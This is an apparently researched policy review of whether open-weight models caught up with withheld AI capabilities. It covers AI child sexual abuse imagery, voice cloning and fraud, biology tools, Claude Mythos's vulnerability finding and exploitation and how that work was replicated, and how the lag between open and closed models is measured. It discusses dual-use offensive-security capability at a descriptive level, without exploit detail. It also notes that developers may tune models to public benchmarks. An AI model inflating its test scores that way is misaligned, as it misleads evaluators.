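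The most serious recorded misuse is child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to examine this material, works to get it taken offline. *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026) reports that the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024 (IWF, *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025.

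The 40 percent in that headline understates the change because it compares six months with twelve. The monthly rate was 2.8 times as high as in 2025. But 2025 was an unusual baseline. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443, and the totals imply that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000. The monthly rate for images in early 2026 was about 1.8 times the 2024 rate. All these figures depend on where the analysts look and what people report to them. IWF thinks that much more circulates on private devices and encrypted networks, where it can't see it.

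### What did open weights add?

Offenders' own behaviour is the best evidence that open weights made a difference. IWF calls open models, which run offline and without moderation, "the tool of choice" for people producing this material. On some dark-web forums, members warn each other against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because a company might keep records and identify them, and a few ban anyone who tries these services. Offenders would presumably lose something important if they had only hosted models.

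Hosted services also cause harm, though perhaps with a different group of users. "Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, require no technical skill. The IWF describes cases at schools in Spain and Romania where boys used such software on girls they knew. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the images may have been edited without AI.

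Large companies' products have failed in similar ways. In January 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised versions of photographs of women and children. X restricted the feature that month, whereas Stability AI had no comparable way to stop people using Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Open and hosted models also overlap, because an app's owner can download an open model, remove the filter and sell access. Nudify apps seldom disclose which models they use, so nobody can say what share of their output depends on open weights. If the share is large, some of the harm attributed to hosted services should also be attributed to open models.

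People had used face-swapping software to make fake pornography since about 2017, and photo editors before that, so some of this abuse would have continued without open-weight or hosted image generators. Open-weight models let people make unlimited new pictures of a chosen person in private, with no company able to refuse. Hosted services with weak safeguards gave some of the same ability to people who would never have installed a model.

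### Voices: three withheld models

In January 2023, Microsoft announced VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. The system converts each second of sound into 75 groups of eight codes. One network predicts the first code of each new group from the text to be spoken and the codes so far, much as GPT-2 predicts the next word, and a second network fills in the other seven. Microsoft described the method in a paper and trained the model on a public collection of 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. But it published neither the source code nor the weights, and it warned that people might use the model to impersonate others or to fool systems that recognise customers by voice.

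Meta said much the same in June 2023 about Voicebox, which could also edit recordings and speak six languages. OpenAI described Voice Engine in March 2024 and gave it to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices to verify their customers. A year later it had not opened the tool to the public.

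| Withheld model | Announced | Speech sample needed | Open-weight model with a similar skill | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | January 2023 | 3 seconds | XTTS, from the start-up Coqui, September 2023 | 8 months |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | 2 seconds | F5-TTS, led by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, October 2024 | 16 months |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | 15 seconds | XTTS was already public | None |

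The delays are approximate because outsiders could not test the closed models, but Meta did publish scores for Voicebox. It reported that a transcription program misheard 1.9 percent of the words Voicebox spoke, and that its voices scored 0.68 for resemblance to the real speaker, on a scale where 1 means identical. The F5-TTS paper reports 2.4 percent and 0.66. Both teams used recordings from the same audiobook collection but not the same selection, so the safest conclusion is that F5-TTS came close. The licence on its weights forbids commercial use, but that would not stop a fraudster.

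Open voice cloning existed before the three better models that Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI withheld. In 2019 Corentin Jemine, a master's student in Belgium, published a program, based on a Google paper, that imitated a voice from five seconds of speech, though not very well. In 2022 James Betker released Tortoise, a slow but far more convincing system trained on his own graphics cards.

Commercial services undermined Microsoft's decision to withhold VALL-E even faster than open models did. ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened its voice-cloning service to the public the same month Microsoft announced the model. Within days, users of the message board 4chan were posting fake clips of celebrities saying abusive things. ElevenLabs responded by limiting cloning to paying customers, who would be easier to trace.

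### Have cloned voices increased fraud?

Cloned voices have made some frauds possible, but nobody knows how many. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, documented cases range from executives who transferred millions to ordinary people who sent money to a caller they believed was a relative. In one experiment it cites, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. This suggests that such calls can work, but it doesn't show how often criminals make them or how many victims would have hung up on a human impostor.

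Statistics on actual fraud are poor. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, which grow when journalists pay more attention as well as when crime increases. Banks and companies may be too embarrassed to report a loss. Victims often can't tell whether the voice was artificial, and if it was, investigators seldom learn which program produced it. No published figures separate fraud committed with open voice models from fraud committed with hosted ones.

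The best-documented case of misuse was political rather than financial, and it involved a hosted product. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, and the magician used ElevenLabs. The company suspended the account, and the Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million. An open model would have imitated the voice about as well, and there would have been no account to suspend.

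In a much earlier case, in 2019, a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a fraudster who sounded on the phone like the chief executive of its parent company. The company's insurer blamed voice-imitating software, though nobody has established which program the caller used.

So there is little evidence that open voice models in particular caused a large increase in fraud. They may matter more for bulk automated calls, where a criminal would want to avoid fees and records. This is a guess based on incentives, and the existing data cannot confirm or refute it.

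### Biology: partial releases

DeepMind cited possible unsafe uses when it withheld the trained weights of AlphaMissense in September 2023, a reason it never gave for AlphaFold 3. AlphaMissense estimates whether changing a single amino acid in a protein is likely to cause disease. DeepMind ran it on all 71 million such changes that altering one letter of human DNA could produce, and classified 89 percent as either probably harmful or probably harmless. It published these predictions and the model's code.

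Publishing the table but withholding the weights was a clever way to separate the model's uses. A doctor who finds an unfamiliar mutation in a patient can look it up in the table without running the model, but anyone who wants predictions for another organism needs the weights. This arrangement also reduced demand for a replica, since most legitimate users already had what they wanted, and open models had for some time been able to score mutations, though less accurately. No such table could have replaced AlphaFold 3, because drug researchers wanted structures for molecules that DeepMind had never seen.

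The developers of two other models published weights but left some material out of the training data. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, trained ESM3-open, the small released version of its protein model ESM3, without a large set of viral proteins. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, which works on DNA, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such exclusions weaken a model in the intended area but are not a durable safeguard.

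The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3 percent of 375 surveyed biological AI tools had any safeguards.

The research institute RAND, working with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has tried to establish which of these tools deserve concern. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how the team collected 1,131 tools from 76 countries, sorted them into eight categories, and assessed 57 of the most advanced for misusable capabilities, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that the team rated 13 of the 57 "Red", its highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they need closer case-by-case review. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

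Of the 13 Red tools, 61.5 percent are fully open, which works out to eight. It would be too late to restrict access to those eight. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the assessment, so a one-off list goes out of date quickly. RAND is now building an observatory that will look for new tools automatically. It will publish summaries but share the detailed assessments only with trusted government users, because a precise ranking of dangerous tools could help someone who wants to cause harm.

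The index measures what the tools might enable, not actual harm. Nobody has publicly documented an attack that depended on an open biological model. One reason is that turning a computer design into a biological agent is difficult. The Belfer Center at Harvard says the remaining barriers include laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment, companies that make DNA to order and experimental testing, but it considers these barriers to be weakening.

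The absence of attacks is weak evidence in any case. If attacks happened at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years would be

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

ESM3-open came out about two and a half years ago. Setting P(0), the probability of no attacks in that time, to 5 percent gives λ = 3.0 / 2.5 = 1.2 attacks a year. Even at an average rate of one attack a year, there would have been a better than 5 percent chance of seeing none so far. Other evidence, such as the practical difficulty of laboratory work, suggests that the true rate is far lower. The absence of attacks adds almost nothing to that evidence, whereas two years of pictures on Civitai were enough to settle whether people would misuse open image models.

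### Controlling the data

Some researchers now want to restrict the data instead of the finished models. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to models or to data where exclusion alone is too weak. In February 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers set out a more detailed scheme in *Science* that would keep nearly all biological data open. A small part, mainly new experimental results from which a model would learn something dangerous about pathogens, would go into tiers with increasingly strict rules about who could use it and on what kind of computer.

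Private data may be an obstacle to anyone copying IsoDDE, and the proposal would create the same obstacle deliberately. It can't do much about data that are already public, and officials would have to judge in advance which results would be dangerous to train on, which researchers themselves often can't do. It would also slow down some vaccine and treatment researchers, so the tiers would have to stay small for scientists to accept them.

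### Which open equivalents do the most harm?

The three fields differ less in how quickly open models appeared than in what people could do with them. Suppose N people want to misuse a model of some kind. Hosted services would refuse or deter a share b of them, and a share s have the means to complete whatever steps remain once the model has done its part. If each success causes harm h, the harm that an open version adds is roughly

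$$H = N \times b \times s \times h$$

With sexual images, N is large, and it is larger still because a model is easy to fit to one person, which lets people act on a grudge or obsession about someone they know. The deterred share, b, is considerable among offenders who fear being traced and smaller among people content to use a nudify app. The picture is itself the harmful product, so no difficult steps remain after the model has run, and s is close to 1. A victim also gains little from proving that an image is fake.

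Many criminals are willing to commit voice fraud, but b has been low because several companies sold voice cloning to almost anyone. A fraudster must still find a victim, tell a plausible story and collect the money. Banks can protect themselves by no longer accepting voices as passwords, and a worried parent can hang up and call the child back. If the hosted services strictly checked consent and identity, b would rise and open voice models would become more important to criminals.

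In biology, N is very small, as is s, the share of ill-intentioned people who could carry out the laboratory work, but h could be enormous. The product might be anything from negligible to worse than the other two fields combined, and counting past incidents can't narrow that range much. It depends heavily on s. A model that only predicts the effects of mutations leaves s nearly unchanged, but one that guided a novice through the practical steps would raise it, so developers of specialised biology tools have to consider which general-purpose assistants people will use alongside them.

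## Did open models reproduce the findings used to justify restricting Claude Mythos?

Claude Mythos is a general-purpose language model, but Anthropic restricted it because of its specialised skill in finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. Soon after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, two security companies reported that cheaper models could find some of the same flaws. Some coverage claimed more than the companies had, as the title of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* suggests. Neither company had tried to reproduce the attacks, which was the area where Anthropic had reported the biggest advance.

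### Anthropic's reasons for the restriction

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. About 50 organisations took part at first, including Cloudflare, Cisco and Mozilla. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million for open-source security groups.

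In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect models like Mythos Preview to favour defenders in the long run, because developers can use them to fix flaws before new software ships. But they say attackers might benefit first if AI companies release the models carelessly. Anthropic therefore limited access, hoping to let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

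The argument depends on two skills that are easy to confuse. Finding a vulnerability means noticing a flaw in a program that somebody could abuse. Exploiting it means building a working attack despite the protections in modern systems. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can often fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them. When Anthropic gave it flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 and got partway on 29 more. Anthropic also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst failure they could cause from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten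 targets.

The best-known example was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Mythos found it and built an attack that gave an outsider full control of a machine, with no human help after the first request. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

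Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically for this skill, and that it came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. That conflicts with Millidge's theory that specialised post-training explains the jump. If Anthropic is right, outsiders would need a comparable general model to reproduce it, which is much harder to make than a set of practice tasks.

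Outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99 percent of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports so that people could later confirm it had not changed them. Anyone who wanted to test other models had to use the few flaws Anthropic had described, which it had chosen because they were impressive.

### AISLE's test on small models

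AISLE, a start-up in Prague, sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws, so it had an interest in showing that customers don't need Mythos. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave the code containing the FreeBSD flaw to eight small or cheap models. Most had open weights, though at least one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did not. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight found the flaw. The smallest was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. OpenAI had released it in August 2025, months before the flaw became public, so it can't have memorised the answer.

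The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, worked out the whole problem, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

These results reproduce selected outputs, much like running the five famous compounds through a copy of Heron. AISLE had already done the searching by picking out the right piece of code. Its prompts also explained how the FreeBSD code fitted into the rest of the system and pointed the models towards the operation that went wrong in the OpenBSD code. Mythos had started from whole projects. It ranked the files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, then many copies of it searched them in parallel, running the software to check possible flaws. Fort argues that any well-designed scaffold would narrow the search in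 the same way, but this test did not include such a scaffold.

Chase Brower raised a more damaging objection. He gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both the flawed and repaired versions and published the results on 9 April. The models flagged the flawed version all 18 times, but also flagged the repaired version 12 of 18 times. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw, and thought the models had done badly even at that.

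False alarms matter more as the amount of code grows. Suppose a share p of the functions in a program have a serious flaw, and a model flags a flawed function with probability s and a sound one with probability f. The chance that a flagged function really has a flaw is

$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}$$

If one function in 1,000 has a flaw, and a model flags every flawed function (s = 1) and two-thirds of sound ones (f = 2/3), as in AISLE's test, the share of its reports that are correct is 0.0015. A reviewer would have to read about 670 reports for each real flaw. The models would probably do better on ordinary code, since the repaired function in the test closely resembles the flawed one. But even if they flagged only 5 percent of sound functions, there would be about 50 false alarms for each real flaw.

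Fort accepted the criticism and said it supported his main point, that the system around the model has to catch such errors and matters more than the model. He was also cautious in his claims about attacks. The small models plausibly outlined how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed the method Mythos had used to get round the main obstacle. AISLE didn't build or run any of the attacks the models suggested.

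### Vidoc's test on public but closed models

Vidoc Security, which also sells AI tools for finding flaws, used two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both are closed models that anyone could pay to use, so the test is evidence about whether Mythos's skill was already commercially available, not about whether a downloadable model had it.

Vidoc gave each model the file that contained the flaw. The model divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each one in opencode, an open-source scaffold, with the rest of the project available for reference. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* gives these results:

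| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan (encryption library) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Not found in 3 runs |
| FFmpeg (video software) | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | Partial | Partial |

A partial result means the model examined the right area but missed the flaw. Its closest attempt on wolfSSL identified a missing check but gave the wrong reason why it mattered. Mythos had used the same flaw to build an attack that could have let a criminal run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

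Semgrep, a maker of code-scanning software, simply asked a range of models, including these two, to find vulnerabilities in the right file, but none found the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw. Dividing the file into chunks, as Vidoc did, probably made a large difference, which fits Fort's view that the system matters.

Vidoc's scans each cost less than $30 per file, which is cheap for somebody who already knows which file to scan. But the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files, so scanning them all could cost up to about $1 million. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen others. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

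Vidoc matched three of five selected findings with at least one public model. It did not try to rebuild Mythos's attack on FreeBSD, and it suggested that any remaining gap between public models and Mythos was more likely to be in building attacks.

OpenMythos is Gomez's guess at Mythos's architecture. Because it has no trained weights, it can't find flaws, and its release did not affect whether people could get Mythos's skill elsewhere.

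### Searching without being told where to look

On 14 April, AISLE answered the complaint about preselected code with nano-analyzer, a simple scanner it released publicly. For each file, a model writes a short briefing, looks for flaws, and reviews its own findings in several rounds. AISLE ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. All of AISLE's work that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost under $100 in model fees, according to Fort's *System Over Model*.

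The FreeBSD scan produced hundreds of candidate bugs. AISLE's staff examined the best 30 to 40 using coding assistants and reported several unfixed bugs. A FreeBSD developer confirmed one of them, in the same part of the system as the flaw Mythos found. Another was a 26-year-old bug that FreeBSD's security team was still investigating. This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new flaws without anyone choosing the code for it.

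The model that scanned the whole kernel, GPT-5.4-nano, is closed. AISLE tested open-weight models only on individual files it knew contained a flaw. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs on the flawed version and all three on the repaired one. GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw in two of three runs and raised no false alarm about it. These results are a clear improvement on the first test, which AISLE achieved by changing the system. Fort admits that the scanner would probably miss many of the flaws that AISLE's commercial product had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

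The closest thing to an open-weight replication came from a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar and teaches courses on finding security flaws with AI. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reports running AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw Mythos found. At first both runs seemed to miss it. Google's Gemma 4 31B cited a safety check that was not in the code. GPT-OSS-20b described the flaw correctly in one of three rounds of review, but the scanner discarded the finding because the other two were undecided.

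Repeating the work on the right file changed the picture. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14. At that rate, the chance of keeping it at least once in two tries is

$$1-\left(\frac{3}{14}\right)^2\approx 0.95$$

Repeated runs also produce more false alarms, which were the bigger problem. Gemma's first run reported 30 flaws. clearbluejar checked them all and found one real defect, unrelated to Mythos. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the 30 to five, and it kept the flaw Mythos had found when clearbluejar added that to the list. All of this cost about $12. So people can find the FreeBSD flaw with a model they run at home, provided they already suspect the right part of the system and are willing to check the results. No open-weight model has found the OpenBSD flaw without help in a comparable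 test.

### AISLE's own discoveries

Rediscovering a published flaw is easier than finding a new one, so AISLE's new discoveries are better evidence of skill. Of the eight security advisories FreeBSD issued in April 2026, three credited AISLE and two credited Anthropic. Fort points out in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* that including the showcased flaw from March makes the count three each. (A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to the software's developers.) In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that AISLE equals Mythos at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them. He also reports that AISLE found 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed in three recent OpenSSL releases.

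These counts depend on how hard each company searched and how quickly it reported what it found. Anthropic was holding thousands of flaws it hadn't yet reported. Levels of ability could therefore differ considerably despite a tie on three flaws.

Outsiders also cannot download AISLE's commercial system, which combines several models, some derived from open-weight ones, with software and expertise the company has built up over more than a year. The system's results support the claim that Anthropic has no monopoly on finding flaws, but they are weaker evidence about what an outsider could do with free weights and nano-analyzer.

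### What happened at curl

The longest public comparison concerns curl, a data transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, including on phones, cars and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never received it, and someone else ran the scan for him. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) says the scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team agreed that only one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity.

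Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Earlier AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, though Stenberg noted that those tools had easier flaws to find because they came first. He also warned that curl, which is one of the most heavily tested programs, was only one project.

The story didn't end with that scan:

| 2026 | System | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
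|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos | 5 | 1 |
| June | AISLE | At least 9 | 6 |
| August | Mythos | 0 | 0 |
| August | AISLE | 29 | 6 within days |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 |

The June release of curl fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026) claimed credit for six, while researchers using Anthropic's models were credited with one and researchers using OpenAI's with another. SecurityWeek noted that there were no public reports of successful attacks on real systems through a flaw in curl. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more. AISLE then sent 29 reports, and curl's team quickly accepted six, all of low severity (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Because Stenberg had announced Mythos's result before AISLE's came in, AISLE couldn't have chosen a favourable comparison afterwards.

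Curl still had vulnerabilities despite the empty August result. By October the project had 22 more to fix, one of them serious enough that the developers brought the next release forward (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). In November a free Anthropic service reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which curl's team accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic doesn't appear to disclose which model the service uses, so the November result may not concern Mythos.

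Mythos missed real flaws in curl that a much smaller company's system found. It was more useful to the developers of Firefox, who fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing it, over ten times as many as they had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Firefox is far larger than curl and has much more code that could contain flaws, which may explain much of the difference.

### How far ahead was Mythos?

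Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on 11 June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploiting vulnerabilities, into one index and fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The trend line describes AI models in general, so the seven months are not an estimate of how long an open-weight model would take to catch up.

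Epoch AI explains that people who had argued Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were often looking at an early version of Mythos, which some testers had used before Anthropic finished the stronger one it gave to Glasswing members. Several of the older tests were also too easy to show a difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better than older models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly published serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The increase could be due to Mythos or to the surge of spending on the search that came with Glasswing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Separating the two effects would require giving Mythos and an older model the same code and budget, but Epoch AI found no test of this kind that was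 still hard enough for the best models.

It did identify a likely advantage for Mythos, which raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. The small open models struggled with both. This advantage is useful in practice because people have to check what the model reports.

Outside testers had mixed views even of these strengths. XBOW, a company that uses AI to test its customers' defences, called Mythos "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less good at confirming that an exploit works, and thought it sometimes overstated the importance of its findings. Companies that tried the leading models consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). This seems to conflict with Anthropic's story about its untrained engineers. Both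 could be true, since an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to sort through everything the model reports.

The FreeBSD, OpenBSD and Botan findings were therefore weak grounds for treating Mythos as unique, since public models could find those flaws with some guidance. Anthropic's exploit results were much stronger grounds, and no replication with open-weight models had covered them by the time of Epoch AI's review.

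### What Glasswing found

On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6 percent to be real and 62.4 percent to be high or critical. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

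Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A further reason it gives for keeping Mythos from the public is that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to a summary of Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

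In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that Anthropic had released too few details for anyone to judge its claims. He also found it strange that so few of the flaws had been fixed. He reportedly advises AISLE, but his complaint about missing details was fair.

Anthropic has since published more about its findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list in September and found that it included only 2,736 of 26,153 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those on the list, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. The record is patchy, since Anthropic's own summary page gave 421 fixes, but it suggests that the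 headline totals overstate how many dangerous flaws Mythos had found.

Garrity also noticed 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Some of those fixes may have been side effects of other work. But if someone found one of the flaws independently, they matched Mythos without a published answer to guide them, unlike in any of the tests on the showcased flaws.

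## How long do closed capabilities stay ahead of open weights?

In June 2026 nobody had used an open-weight model to match Mythos's record at building attacks, but by the end of September Anthropic's own researchers thought somebody had. Researchers use "lag" to mean the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure it.

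### Counting the days

To measure a lag, somebody has to choose a test, a set of closed models and a day to count from. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Let F(t) be the best score that any publicly available closed model had reached by date t. If the best open-weight model scores s, the lag on day d is

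$$L(d) = d - \min\{t : F(t) \ge s\}$$

In other words, find the first day on which a closed model scored at least as well, and count the days since then.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so it took 64 days to catch up. The lag can also be measured as the time since a closed model reached the level of the best open-weight model. By 3 December that was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out.

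Open-weight models' lag behind closed models grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model is released. If a new leading open-weight model came out every 100 days and was always 64 days behind at launch, the lag would range from 64 to 164 days and average 114. Launch-day figures alone would therefore make open models look nearly twice as close as they are on average.

Raschka gives launch-day lags for several well-known models:

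| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

These figures don't show how long today's best closed model will stay out of reach, which matters more to somebody defending a computer network. On 3 December the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. No open-weight model had matched it, so the full length of its lead was still unknown. Researchers can only measure leads that have ended, so the skills hardest to copy enter the statistics last.

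### Why general estimates range from four months to ten

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better.

The measured lag depends heavily on the test for whether an open model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if the model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. An open model can therefore count as having caught up with a closed one that is probably better. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

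The stricter rule also has a problem, because a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores can change the lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 on the index when it came out on 7 April, and GPT-5, which was eight months older, scored 150.00. Under the strict rule GLM-5.1 had not caught GPT-5, so it was eight months behind. Another tenth of a point would have taken it past GPT-5 and could have cut the lag by as much as three months, although each score is uncertain by several points.

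The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing it.

The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to well-known public tests, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Epoch AI also suspects heavier tuning and says its four-month figure may therefore be too low.

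*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that this open-weight model trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 41.7 and 78.0. The tests involve different tasks, so familiarity with the public test may not explain the whole difference. Still, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

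Some biases make the gap on private tests look too large. People who run these tests often rent open models from third-party hosts to keep the questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Closed developers have also had access to parts of some "private" tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics test. The gap may therefore be somewhat shorter than 8 to 10 months, but it is probably longer than 4 to 6 months for work that doesn't resemble a public test.

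The measured lag also depends on how unreleased closed models are counted. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. An open-weight equivalent's lag would be 117 days longer if counted from the announcement, and even the announcement comes after the company first has a working model. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That rule excludes Mythos Preview, which only selected users had. It is reasonable for a customer choosing between products, but for judging a restricted release, the lag has to be counted from when the selected users get the model.

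### Measuring one speciality: cybersecurity

General indexes average over many skills, but a developer usually restricts a model because of a single skill. Of these skills, cybersecurity is the best measured, because two governments now test for it.

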